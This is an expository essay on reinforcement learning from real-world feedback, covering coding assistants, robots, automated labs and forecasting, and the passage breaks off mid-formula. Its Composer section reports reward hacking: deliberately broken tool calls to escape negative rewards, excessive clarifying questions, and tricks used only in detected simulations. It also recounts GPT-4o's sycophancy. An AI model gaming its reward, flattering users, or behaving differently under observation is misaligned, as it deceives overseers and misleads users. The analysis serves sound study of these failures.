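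Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to tell, without another judge, when training stops helping. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how probable those answers would have been without the rubric. As the model learns what the rubric asks for, the gap between the answers' probability with and without the rubric narrows. When the gap stops narrowing, training has probably stopped helping. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

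A rubric that lacks needed criteria still has to be revised. *RubricArmor* repairs faulty criteria before training begins. Other researchers write new criteria during training by comparing pairs of the model's answers, because a fixed rubric can't account for habits that the model hasn't yet developed. Every revision adds to the set-up cost. If an expert spent ten minutes updating each of 20,000 rubrics, one round would cost \$500,000, so it makes sense to let a model draft the changes and have experts check a sample. A program can also check any part of an answer that has a definite value, such as a dose. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites work in which a mixture of verifiable and rubric rewards did better than either alone.

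Human spot checks can catch the most serious failures at modest cost. If doctors compare 50 pairs of answers from before and after training, without seeing the rubric, and spend ten minutes on each pair, the check costs \$1,250. If they chose the untrained model as often as the three leading models did, they would pick it in about 39 of the 50 pairs, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 such checks. Smaller declines are much more expensive to find. Reliably detecting a preference of 55% to 45% takes around 800 pairs, or \$20,000 for each version of the model a developer checks.

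## A coding assistant that learns from its users

Rubrics and judge models imitate a reader's verdict on an answer. A company whose product people use all day can instead record what they do with each answer. The users bring their own tasks and judge the results as they work, so nobody has to build an environment or hire graders. Cursor has trained two models this way, one that completes code as the user types and one that carries out whole programming requests. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the editor became Grok Build in November.

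### A reward for pressing Tab

The smaller model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit. Whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, Tab can show a suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key or ignore. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and explains how Cursor trains the model on this traffic.

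Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive exactly when p, the chance that the user accepts the suggestion, is above 25%. A closing bracket that the user will accept nine times in ten earns +0.65 on average, so the model learns to show it. A guess at the name of the next function, with a one in ten chance of being accepted, earns −0.15 on average, so the model learns to show nothing. One accepted suggestion makes up for three unwanted ones. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.

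An older approach leaves the model unchanged and filters its output. In 2022, a programmer who reverse-engineered GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, found a small statistical model that scored each situation using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor preferred to change Tab itself, because Tab's representation of the code holds far more information than 11 features.

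The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures refer to the same amount of typing, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old acceptance rate was 30%, users would have accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions and ignored 700. The new model would show 790, of which users would accept 303 and ignore 487. So the gain seems to have come from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, as the reward encouraged, rather than from finding more good ones. These are Cursor's own figures, and an accepted suggestion can still turn out to be wrong.

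### Why the data must be fresh

A user's verdict on a suggestion arrives within seconds. Even so, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours for each update, because it had to send the new model to users and collect their reactions before it could train again. It could have saved time by reusing old reactions, but the mathematics of the method gets in the way. The direction in which to change the model's weights θ is

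∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s, θ)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the action the model takes, π is the probability that it takes that action, and R is the reward. Following the formula makes each action more likely in proportion to its reward, averaged over the actions the model takes. The average has to be over the current model's actions, but after every update the recorded actions come from an older model.

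Suppose Tab often shows a certain kind of suggestion and users accept it 20% of the time. The average reward is −0.05, so the update makes Tab show such suggestions less often. The new model shows them only in the clearest cases, where users accept 40% and the average reward is +0.15, so the next update shouldn't reduce them further. But if the developer trains again on the old reactions, the average reward is still −0.05, and the model keeps showing fewer until it drops good suggestions too.

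A standard correction weights each old example by the probability of its action under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. This works while the two models are similar. But if the old model took an action 1% of the time and the new one takes it 20% of the time, each old example of that action counts twenty times, and a few lucky or unlucky results can dominate the update.

The acceptable delay therefore depends on how much the model has changed since it produced the data, and only indirectly on the number of hours. A developer can pause updates until the scores arrive, which keeps the data fresh but leaves processors idle, or keep updating the model and accept that the scores apply to an older version.

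### Five hours from reaction to release

Cursor trains Composer, its larger model, mostly in simulation, where it accepts data from slightly older versions of the model. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), some computers generate rollouts while others update the weights. The rollout machines can receive new weights partway through a task, so at least the later part of the rollout comes from a recent version. Cursor sends only the changes in the weights, which compress to a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion parameters.

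Engineering of this kind can shorten every step except the user's reaction. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview with Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the computing company Fireworks AI, reports that a training update in simulation takes five to fifteen minutes. If Cursor updated the model every ten minutes and users took an hour to react, each reaction would apply to a model about six versions old. If users took a day, that model would be 144 versions old.

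Cursor therefore waits for real users to respond before it updates the model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards. It computes one adjustment to all the weights, then tests the new version to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users and the cycle starts again.

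Cursor does this because the user is the hardest part of a programming session to simulate. A virtual machine can reproduce a computer almost perfectly, but a model that plays the user makes errors that Composer would also learn from. Cassano adds that Composer sometimes detects that an environment is simulated and tries tricks that it doesn't use in production.

The post reports an A/B test, which gives two groups of users different versions and compares the results. Cursor ran it on Composer 1.5 among users who let the editor choose their model:

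| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

These figures are the company's own and come without error bars. The post also omits the starting rates, the number of users, the length of the test, and whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. Assuming starting rates still gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If 80% of edits stayed in the code before and the change is relative, the new rate is 81.8%, and reliably detecting the difference takes about 7,300 edits per version. If 10% of edits drew a dissatisfied reply, detecting a fall to 9.7% takes about 140,000 edits per version. Cursor probably has enough users for both, though the true requirements are higher because edits by the same person aren't independent.

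More seriously, the first two measures may not be independent of the training. Cassano declined to say what rewards Cursor uses, but whether edits stay and whether users complain are the obvious candidates. If the company based rewards on those, the test confirms that training improved those measures among real users, but it is weaker evidence that the code was better.

### One attempt per request

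Real-time training needs large batches because of the same arithmetic. Suppose a cycle gathers five billion tokens and an average request uses 100,000. That gives 50,000 scored requests, which is enough to detect the reported improvement in lasting edits but not the reported reduction in complaints. A single update produces only part of these changes, so its effect is even harder to distinguish from noise.

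Users also give less information per request than a simulation does. Each request produces only one rollout, so the developer can't compare several attempts at the same task to estimate how hard it was. Suppose half of all requests are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 30% success rate. More than a third of the variance in scores around the 60% average then comes from the difficulty of the request, not from how well the model handled it. Removing that part would let a developer reach the same precision with about five-eighths as many scores.

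Large batches take longer to collect, and changing the model in the meantime makes the data stale. Cassano calls the result inefficient, with few, very large updates and processors that sit idle for long periods. More users would shorten the wait, so the method favours companies that already have a popular product. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* offers an open-source version of the accept-or-reject loop, but most developers who install it won't have 400 million requests a day.

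The method also needs a model that is already useful, because people stop using an assistant that fails, and without users there are no scores. Cursor first trains Composer in simulation to reason and use its tools, and only then improves it on live traffic.

### Who pays for the bad versions

A score from a user costs Cursor almost nothing, because the company would have run the model for that user anyway. But reinforcement learning has to try actions whose results are uncertain, and Dzhulgakov points out that a bad attempt in the product gives a user a worse tool, whereas a bad attempt in simulation wastes some processor time.

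A bad update to Tab does very little harm to each user. If it added one useless suggestion per thousand requests, users would see about 33,000 more of them in a two-hour cycle. At one second each, that is nine hours of attention, divided among so many users that hardly anyone would notice. A bad edit by Composer can cost one developer much more. At \$150 an hour, five minutes of repair comes to \$12.50.

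Any assistant makes mistakes, so only the harm beyond that counts against the method. The same users also benefit if later versions improve. Tests before each release stop some bad versions. Cursor's main test set, CursorBench, uses requests from its own engineers' work, with a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7–10 in two public sets of software repairs. It also covers code quality and the model's behaviour during a session. A fault that these tests don't measure still reaches users, and the company learns of it from their complaints.

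### Avoiding a bad score

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer learned to avoid having its work judged. One involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding every example with an invalid call, which seems a reasonable way to clean data. Composer then learned to make a broken call on purpose when a task was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not produce a negative reward.

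Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then earns −0.4 on average. If attempts with broken calls are discarded, they in effect earn 0, so making a broken call is the better choice. Cursor fixed this by keeping those attempts and counting them as failures. In this example, each would earn −1, which is worse than the −0.4 average for a real attempt.

In the other case, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, so the behaviour looked sensible in any single session, but over many updates the share of responses that contained an edit fell steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised. It did not publish the new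 formula.

Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, and this works well because acting has a higher expected reward once the chance of acceptance passes 25%. According to the post, a quirk in Composer's reward meant that the incentive to hold back never reversed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with. In their view, a model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, but when it cheats real users who need working code, their complaints expose every hack. This is convincing for failures that users can see. But according to the post, monitoring caught the flood of questions, not complaints, and its argument that a higher reward means a better model holds only if the reward captures what users want.

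### When users reward the wrong answer

OpenAI accidentally tested that assumption in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the button feedback probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it remains unclear how much of the damage came from the buttons alone.

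OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the new model's sycophancy. Its standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small A/B test suggested that users liked it. An A/B test of what users like can't show that a model has become too eager to please them. Cursor's test has the same weakness if it measures what the training rewarded.

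This could happen even if every user clicked honestly. Someone who describes a plan to leave a job and put all their savings into a friend's company may like being encouraged and press thumbs-up at once, but whether the encouragement was good for them depends on what happens over the next year. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But a reward based on whether people are still content after three months would not be available until then.

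Code offers some protection because it also has to run, pass tests and satisfy the colleagues who review it. Those checks are less likely to catch a security hole or a clumsy design that causes trouble six months later. An edit with a flaw they miss stays in the code and draws no complaint, so measures like those in Cursor's A/B test would count it as a success.

Fast updates also leave less time to notice a problem that emerges slowly. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong and began withdrawing the model on Monday. It had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. An assistant updated every five hours would go through nine or ten more versions in two days, each trained on users' reactions to the previous one.

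### Longer tasks and rarer verdicts

In early 2026, most Composer sessions were short enough for users to react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. The company would then get fewer but clearer reactions, because users would judge finished work rather than a single edit.

Pull requests already provide one such signal. When an agent finishes a change, it can submit a pull request, which the project's owners either merge into the code or turn down. Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents on GitHub, counted 858,450 public pull requests from Cursor's agent over eight weeks in late summer and autumn 2026, of which owners merged 72.7%. At that rate, each decision carries about 0.85 bits of information, close to the maximum of one bit for a choice between two outcomes. A merge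 also means more than pressing the Tab key to accept a suggestion, because somebody has accepted responsibility for the change.

However, there are only about 3,200 pull requests every five hours, compared with over 80 million Tab requests. Counting private projects would add more, but probably not enough to close the gap. Decisions on pull requests also take time, so Amplifying leaves out roughly the last ten days to allow recent proposals to be settled. Credit assignment is also harder when one decision covers a whole project.

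Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor was still trying to shorten its cycle to keep training stable while it found the right settings, but that it would have to lengthen the cycle later as tasks grew. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* likewise lists better use of longer-term training signals as future work.

Cursor's later announcements describe longer tasks but give no results from a slower feedback loop with users. Its account of Composer 2.5 and *Introducing Grok 4.6*, from August 2026, concentrate on artificial tasks and don't mention user reactions, so it is unclear whether the company still trains on them. For the next model, Grok 4.7, Cursor ran reinforcement learning for longer and gave more weight to problems that take many hours. *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta* reproduces the company's announcement of a workspace for still longer tasks, in which a coordinating agent keeps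 track of a project over months and delegates to thousands of other agents. A user can react to pieces of such a project every day, but can't judge the whole until it is finished.

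## Robots and laboratories

A software agent can practise in a thousand copies of a repository at once, and discarding a copy erases a failed attempt. A robot learning to fold a shirt, by contrast, has to practise in real time, and somebody has to crumple the shirt again after each attempt. Failed attempts wear out motors and break cups, and a chemical reaction uses up its ingredients whether or not it works. A person, a camera or an instrument then has to measure the result.

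DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million rollouts. A robot may need ten minutes to assemble a cardboard box, and at that pace one robot working day and night would need about 100 years to make as many attempts. Robot developers usually have only hundreds or thousands of scored attempts, so they need methods that learn more from each one.

### Learning to make espresso

Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose robot models, published one of the fuller accounts of training on real trials. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that controls a pair of robot arms. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "make me an espresso" and produces joint movements 50 times a second. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, then practised particular tasks itself.

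Human raters assessed each attempt on several aspects of quality, and the researchers combined their assessments into a single verdict of success or failure. Making an espresso can take up to 200 seconds, so one verdict may cover 10,000 movement commands.

To assign credit, a second network acts as a value function and predicts how many steps remain before the task succeeds. Every step costs the robot one point, and failure brings a large penalty. The credit for an action depends on how the prediction changes over the next 50 steps:

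A = (steps expected before) − (steps expected after) − 50

Suppose the network predicts that 1,000 steps remain and, 50 steps later, predicts that 940 remain. The estimate has fallen by 60 steps in 50, so the action gets +10. If the robot instead fumbles the filter holder and the estimate rises to 1,100, the action gets −150.

Training then labels the better actions "Advantage: positive" and the rest "Advantage: negative". The model learns to produce each kind of action in response to its label, and when the robot is in use, its input always includes the positive label. Because this is a form of imitation, it can use human demonstrations and attempts by older versions of the model. Cursor's Tab model needed fresh reactions after every update, but robots could collect such data only very slowly. When Amin and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that works best with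 fresh data, on the same shirt-folding data, the robot folded far fewer shirts per hour.

The paper gives no total for robot hours, but the time limits for each task allow a rough estimate:

| Task | Attempts | With human corrections | Time limit | Robot hours if every attempt ran to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 0 | 200 s | 33 |
| Espresso | 843 | 429 | 200 s | 47 |
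| Varied laundry | 737 | 287 | 500 s | 102 |
| Cardboard boxes | 1,920 | 720 | 600 s | 320 |

Three robots shared the work on boxes, so even 320 hours of robot time would take less than five days of continuous running, plus time for resets.

Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry and roughly halved the failure rate. The final model succeeded in over 90% of attempts on every task except varied laundry, and it once made espresso for 13 hours straight. In many attempts, an expert took over the controls to correct a mistake, so part of the improvement may have come from copying people. But the robots practised on T-shirts and shorts without corrections and still completed 50% more per hour after two rounds of practice.

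Two rounds is far fewer than the about 650 used for R1-Zero. It was enough partly because the model could already do the tasks fairly well. For box assembly, output per hour fell after the first round and rose to twice its original level after the second, so a developer who stopped after one round would have concluded that the method didn't work.

### Two hours of training, fifteen minutes of movement

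A robot can learn faster if it practises only the part of a task that goes wrong. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a large model picks up an Ethernet cable and brings it to the socket, and a small network learns to adjust its movements during the insertion. The small network can update hundreds of times a second, so the robot improves after each attempt. Across four tasks, including driving a tiny screw and fastening a zip tie, the company reports that training made the most precise stages up to three times faster. Half of the trained robot's insertions were faster than any human operator's demonstration.

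Training on the Ethernet task took two hours, but the robot produced data for only 15 minutes of that time. Resets and other overhead took the remaining 105 minutes. Doubling the robot's speed would have saved less than eight minutes, while halving the overhead would have saved more than 50.

A robot can be taught to put things back, but this can be harder than the task. A cube that misses a bowl can end up anywhere on or under the table. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid most resets by giving the robot several tasks in the same workspace. If the cube is in the bowl, the robot can practise taking it out, and if the cube is on the table, it can practise putting it in. A model that processes both images and text identifies which of eight tasks are possible in the current scene.

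The robot chooses among the possible tasks, favouring those it does badly. It picks each task with probability proportional to 1 − p, where p is its success rate over the last 20 attempts at that task. With three possible tasks at 90%, 60% and 30%, the probabilities are about 8%, 33% and 58%. A small minimum probability keeps mastered tasks in rotation in case the robot gets worse at them. The rule works only if the robot sometimes succeeds at every task, because a task at which it always failed would receive the highest priority even though the robot would learn nothing from it.

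In a six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, about one every 47 seconds, and a person had to restore the scene 30 times. Across the eight tasks, the success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. A wider range of tasks reduced the human work needed to collect rewards here, because each task set up the next. This sequencing would be harder to arrange for work that can't be undone, such as cutting vegetables.

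*ENPIRE* (2026) instead has coding agents write reset programs. The agents combine existing software for recognising objects, tracking their position and planning a path for the arm, and they use the force on the gripper to detect when something slips. Writing the program adds to the set-up cost, but later resets need no human labour unless the program fails.

### A camera as judge

A robot working without human supervision also needs its attempts scored. Fang and colleagues give the model that chooses the tasks pictures taken before and after each attempt, and ask it whether the task succeeded. The earlier picture helps because, for example, a closed drawer counts as a success only if it was open before the attempt.

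How much a poor judge costs is clearest in an experiment by Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*. They trained a robot arm on two tasks with three different judges, which were a person and two models that watched a video of each attempt. One model was Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and the other was RoboReward 8B, which Lee and colleagues had trained specifically to score robot videos. They then tested each trained robot 20 times:

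| Judge during training | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 tests, so the gap between RoboReward and the human judge could be chance, but the gap between Gemini and the human judge on the first task is too large to be chance. The robot made the same number of movements with each judge, so inaccurate scoring wasted most of the practice.

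Human judgement also takes little time at this scale. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so a run of full-length attempts would contain about 86. A person who needed ten seconds to judge each one would spend about 15 minutes per run. Automatic judges become worthwhile when many robots practise for days, or when a robot practises somewhere without staff.

A judge can also be accurate in one setting and inaccurate in another. Lee and colleagues tested how well 22 models scored videos from many laboratories on a scale from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success). GPT-5 was wrong by an average of 0.28 points on one collection and 1.37 on another. A developer therefore has to check a judge on the robot, camera and task it will be used with.

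Most large collections of robot videos show successful demonstrations, and a judge trained on few failures can't recognise them well. Lee and colleagues created failures from successful videos by cutting them short or changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot. Without these artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

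### Simulators and learned world models

Another option is to do most of the training in simulation. A simulator calculates the outcome of each attempt from the laws of motion, so an attempt requires only computation, and thousands can run at the same time. Because the simulator tracks the position of every object, it can also reset the scene and score the attempt. According to Lee and colleagues, most early work on reinforcement learning for robots trained in simulation and then transferred the result to a real machine.

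A simulator needs values for friction, weight and stiffness, and small errors in these can matter a lot. If a simulated plug is slightly too slippery, the robot may learn to push it in at an angle that works in the simulator but jams in a real socket. This is a form of reward hacking. Developers often vary friction, weight and lighting at random during training so that the robot can't rely on one wrong value, but this protects only against errors in the properties they vary. Cloth, liquids and bending cardboard, which most of Physical Intelligence's tasks involve, are especially hard to simulate.

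A learned world model replaces the equations with a network that predicts what the cameras will show next if the robot makes a certain movement. It learns from recordings, so nobody has to measure the friction of a sleeve. But each prediction builds on the previous one, so errors accumulate. If a model predicts each second correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 13% chance of getting all 200 seconds of making an espresso right.

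World models are also least reliable for unusual movements, which are rare in recordings but common while a robot is learning. A world model trained on thousands of recordings of cups arriving safely, and hardly any of cups falling, may predict that a cup stays in the gripper however fast the arm swings. The robot would then learn to swing its arm fast. Real trials can expose such errors and provide recordings to help correct them in the next version of the model, so simulators and world models reduce the number of real trials needed but do not eliminate them.

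### Six rounds of protein synthesis

Laboratory experiments are often slower than robot tasks, but many can run at the same time. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project to make a protein more cheaply. GPT-5 designed the experiments, and robots in Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston carried them out.

The process, cell-free protein synthesis, makes proteins without living cells. It mixes the contents of broken-up bacteria with DNA that encodes the protein, an energy source, salts and other ingredients. Changing the amount of one ingredient can alter the best amount of another, so the best mixture is hard to work out in advance. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the yield from the brightness.

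*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the steps in each round of experiments. GPT-5 specified 78 mixtures, with four copies of each, for a plastic plate with 384 small wells. The remaining wells held samples of known strength and controls. A program checked that the laboratory could make the plate, including whether the volumes in each well added up correctly. Robots then dispensed the ingredients, usually kept the plate at 30°C for about 20 hours, and measured the light. GPT-5 received the yields as a file and designed the next round.

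| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 worked from general knowledge |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | More ingredients, many of them GPT-5's suggestions |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Web access, analysis software, the best published recipe, better DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A rubric for selecting designs |

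GPT-5 designed 480 of the more than 580 plates used in the project. The project tested about 36,000 mixtures, an average of 6,000 per round. It took six months, including two months for the last three rounds.

The best new recipe cost \$422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous best of \$698. About half of the reduction came from raising the yield from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre, and the rest came from cutting the mixture's cost per litre from \$1,676 to about \$1,283.

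### Many results per round, but few rounds

Running the mixtures one after another, at 20 hours each, would have taken 82 years. Parallel trials were also cheap. Each well held 20 microlitres of ingredients, worth about 3.4 cents at \$1,676 per litre. Four copies of a mixture cost 13 cents, about three times as much as a single R1-Zero rollout. Many of the early mixtures cost more, and the estimate excludes plates, instruments and staff, but it shows why a chemical result can take a long time to obtain without being expensive. Robot arms lack this advantage because each additional parallel trial needs another robot.

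Large rounds can also reveal small improvements. In the first plates, the standard deviation in yield among copies of the same mixture was often more than 40% of the mean. Averaging four copies halves this to about 20%, which would still hide a 10% improvement. Smith and colleagues diluted some ingredients so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, which reduced the typical variation to 17%, or about 8.5% for an average of four. With thousands of mixtures, GPT-5 could average further by comparing all those that contained an ingredient with all those that didn't. In the last round, mixtures with spermidine, a cheap additive, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it.

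Running more experiments in each round can't fully make up for having few rounds. Suppose experimenters try random variations on the best mixture so far, and the results follow a bell curve around it. On average, the best of 600 variations lies about 3.1 standard deviations above the centre, and the best of 6,000 about 3.7. Ten times as many experiments therefore bring only about 20% more progress in a round. Ten rounds of 600 would get roughly eight times as far as one round of 6,000, assuming measurements are exact and there is always room to improve. Real experiments meet neither condition, but using early results to choose later experiments still gives an advantage.

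Faster reactions would have saved little time. The last three rounds took about 20 days each, while a reaction took less than a day. The rest of the time went to other steps, including designing plates, preparing ingredients, waiting for machines and retesting promising mixtures. To run more rounds, a laboratory would have to shorten these steps first.

### From small wells to test tubes

The well plates were themselves a proxy. Reactions usually yield more in larger tubes, probably because they get more oxygen, and the 40% saving comes from 2-millilitre tubes that people tested by hand. Comparing some of the best mixtures shows how much the setting matters:

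| Mixture | Yield in well plates (g/L) | Yield in tubes (g/L) | Cost per gram in tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best published recipe | about 0.25 | 2.39 | \$698 |
| 1777863_77 | 0.29 | 3.04 | \$422 |
| 1793122_35 | 0.72 | 3.04 | \$430 |
| 1793119_36 | 0.78 | 2.77 | \$466 |

The mixture that was cheapest in tubes was barely better than the old recipe when tested in well plates. A laboratory that kept only the mixture with the highest plate yield would have missed it. The plate yields of the last two mixtures varied a lot between copies, so their order is uncertain, but the difference between plates and tubes is far too large to be noise. Smith and colleagues avoided the problem by testing a varied selection of good mixtures in tubes.

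It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. The largest jump came in round 4, when GPT-5 gained web access, software and the best published recipe, and the laboratory switched to better DNA and cell extract. Any of these changes could have helped, and no comparison isolates their effects. People also wrote the robots' protocols, bought new ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines.

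OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers only one protein and one production system. When the researchers tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected six of them and a more sensitive test detected nine. All the authors work or used to work for the two companies, which paid for the project.

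### Reading results and training on them

In this project, GPT-5 used experimental feedback but apparently wasn't trained on it with reinforcement learning. Smith and colleagues describe giving it the results to read and don't mention any change to its weights. This worked well within the project because GPT-5 could use a file of results immediately in the next round. But a copy of GPT-5 that hasn't read the file would know no more about protein synthesis than before.

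Smith and colleagues argue that the project produced enough data for reinforcement learning. This is plausible in terms of quantity, since its almost 150,000 measurements exceed the 24,000 rollouts that improved a small model's software repairs. However, GPT-5 designed a whole plate at a time, so the project contains only about 480 rollouts, each with 78 scores. All of them concern the same task, whereas the *DAPO* training set had 17,000 different problems. A model trained on these plates might therefore learn little beyond how to make one green protein. To make a model better at designing experiments in general, a developer would probably need results from hundreds of different projects, each with its own set-up cost.

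Laboratory results already train specialised models. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work on the same process, including *Large scale active-learning-guided exploration for in vitro protein production optimization* (Borkowski and colleagues, 2020). In active learning, a model predicts the results of untested experiments, the laboratory runs the most useful ones, and the model trains on the results. The model's weights change with each round, but it can only predict results for the kind of experiment it was trained on. Start-ups such as Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences are building automated laboratories because they expect experimental results to train much more general scientific models. That expectation needs support from published comparisons of a model before and after such training.

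Robots provide stronger evidence that training on physical results can improve a general model's weights. Physical Intelligence achieved its espresso and laundry results this way, although it trained a separate version of the model for each task.

### Choosing what to measure

If measurements are expensive, a developer can try to predict most results and measure only a few. Smith and colleagues tried a simple version of this in their first three rounds, when another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs before the laboratory ran them. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without scoring. The researchers didn't determine whether the scores helped, but the scores clearly could not replace the experiments.

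A predictor that learns from real measurements is more likely to work. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) set out the general problem, in which a system decides after each action whether to pay to see its reward. Its examples include clinical trials, where checking a patient's condition requires expensive tests. *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Metni and colleagues, 2022) tested a practical method on chemistry and engineering problems. The scores that stood in for real measurements all came from calculations, some of them slow, so the results show what the method could save in a laboratory, but it was not tried in one.

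In one task, a system builds molecules step by step, with the goal of making them more like medicines. Three networks predict each molecule's score, and the system trains mostly on their predictions. It occasionally calculates the real scores of the molecules for which the three predictions differ most, and adds those scores to the networks' training data. If the networks predict 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, the standard deviation is 0.01, and calculating the real score would probably add little. If they predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, it is 0.29, and the real score would show which network is closest.

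| Task | Real scores | Predicted scores | Predictions per real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building molecules | 4,000 | 200,000 | 50 |
| Improving given molecules | 4,000 | 25,000 | 6 |
| Reducing drag on a wing | 3,000 | 9,000,000 | 3,000 |

Each real score for the wing required an airflow simulation lasting two to three minutes. At 2.5 minutes each, nine million simulations would take 43 years, while 3,000 take about five days. For the wing, the method chose which designs to simulate by their reward rather than by disagreement.

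Continuing to measure during training was essential for two of the three tasks. When Eberhard and colleagues trained the predictor only once, the molecule-building system found molecules that scored highly only because the predictor overestimated them. The predictor was trained on small molecules, but the system was building larger ones. Without new measurements, the wing-design system hardly improved on its starting design. In the third task, improving given molecules, the predictor did just as well without updates. There, the system could make only five changes, so it stayed close to the molecules the predictor was trained on.

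This suggests that the main benefit comes from measuring wherever training has led the model, and less from the exact rule for picking measurements. Eberhard and colleagues note that even random choices among recently visited molecules can work well. Disagreement among the three networks is also an imperfect guide, because they can all make the same error, as a panel of judge models can, and in a noisy laboratory they may disagree about a mixture only because its measurements vary.

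The method requires a real score as soon as the system requests one, and Eberhard and colleagues say it suits delayed rewards poorly. A laboratory could adapt it by collecting several thousand uncertain cases and measuring them together, as Ginkgo's plates would allow. The model would then have to train on old predictions until the results came back. After three weeks of this, it could move far from the mixtures the predictor was trained on, and the next round of measurements would only show that the supposed improvements were errors. As with Cursor's updates, the alternative is to pause training and leave the processors idle.

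## Forecasts, treatments and policies whose outcomes take months or years

Better logistics could have shortened the three weeks that Ginkgo's laboratory needed for each of its last rounds, but they can't bring forward an election or let researchers measure a school reform's effect on adult earnings before the pupils grow up.

Forecasting is the easiest of these cases because grading takes almost no work. After an election, for example, anyone can look up who won. A forecast also rarely influences the event, so a developer can use one outcome to score any number of forecasts, including those a model makes years after the event.

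### Training on questions that history has settled

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions that had already resolved on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, and gave a language model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned about the question and stated a probability. The researchers could score this forecast immediately because the outcome was already known.

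The reward was the negative of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error:

R = −(p − y)²

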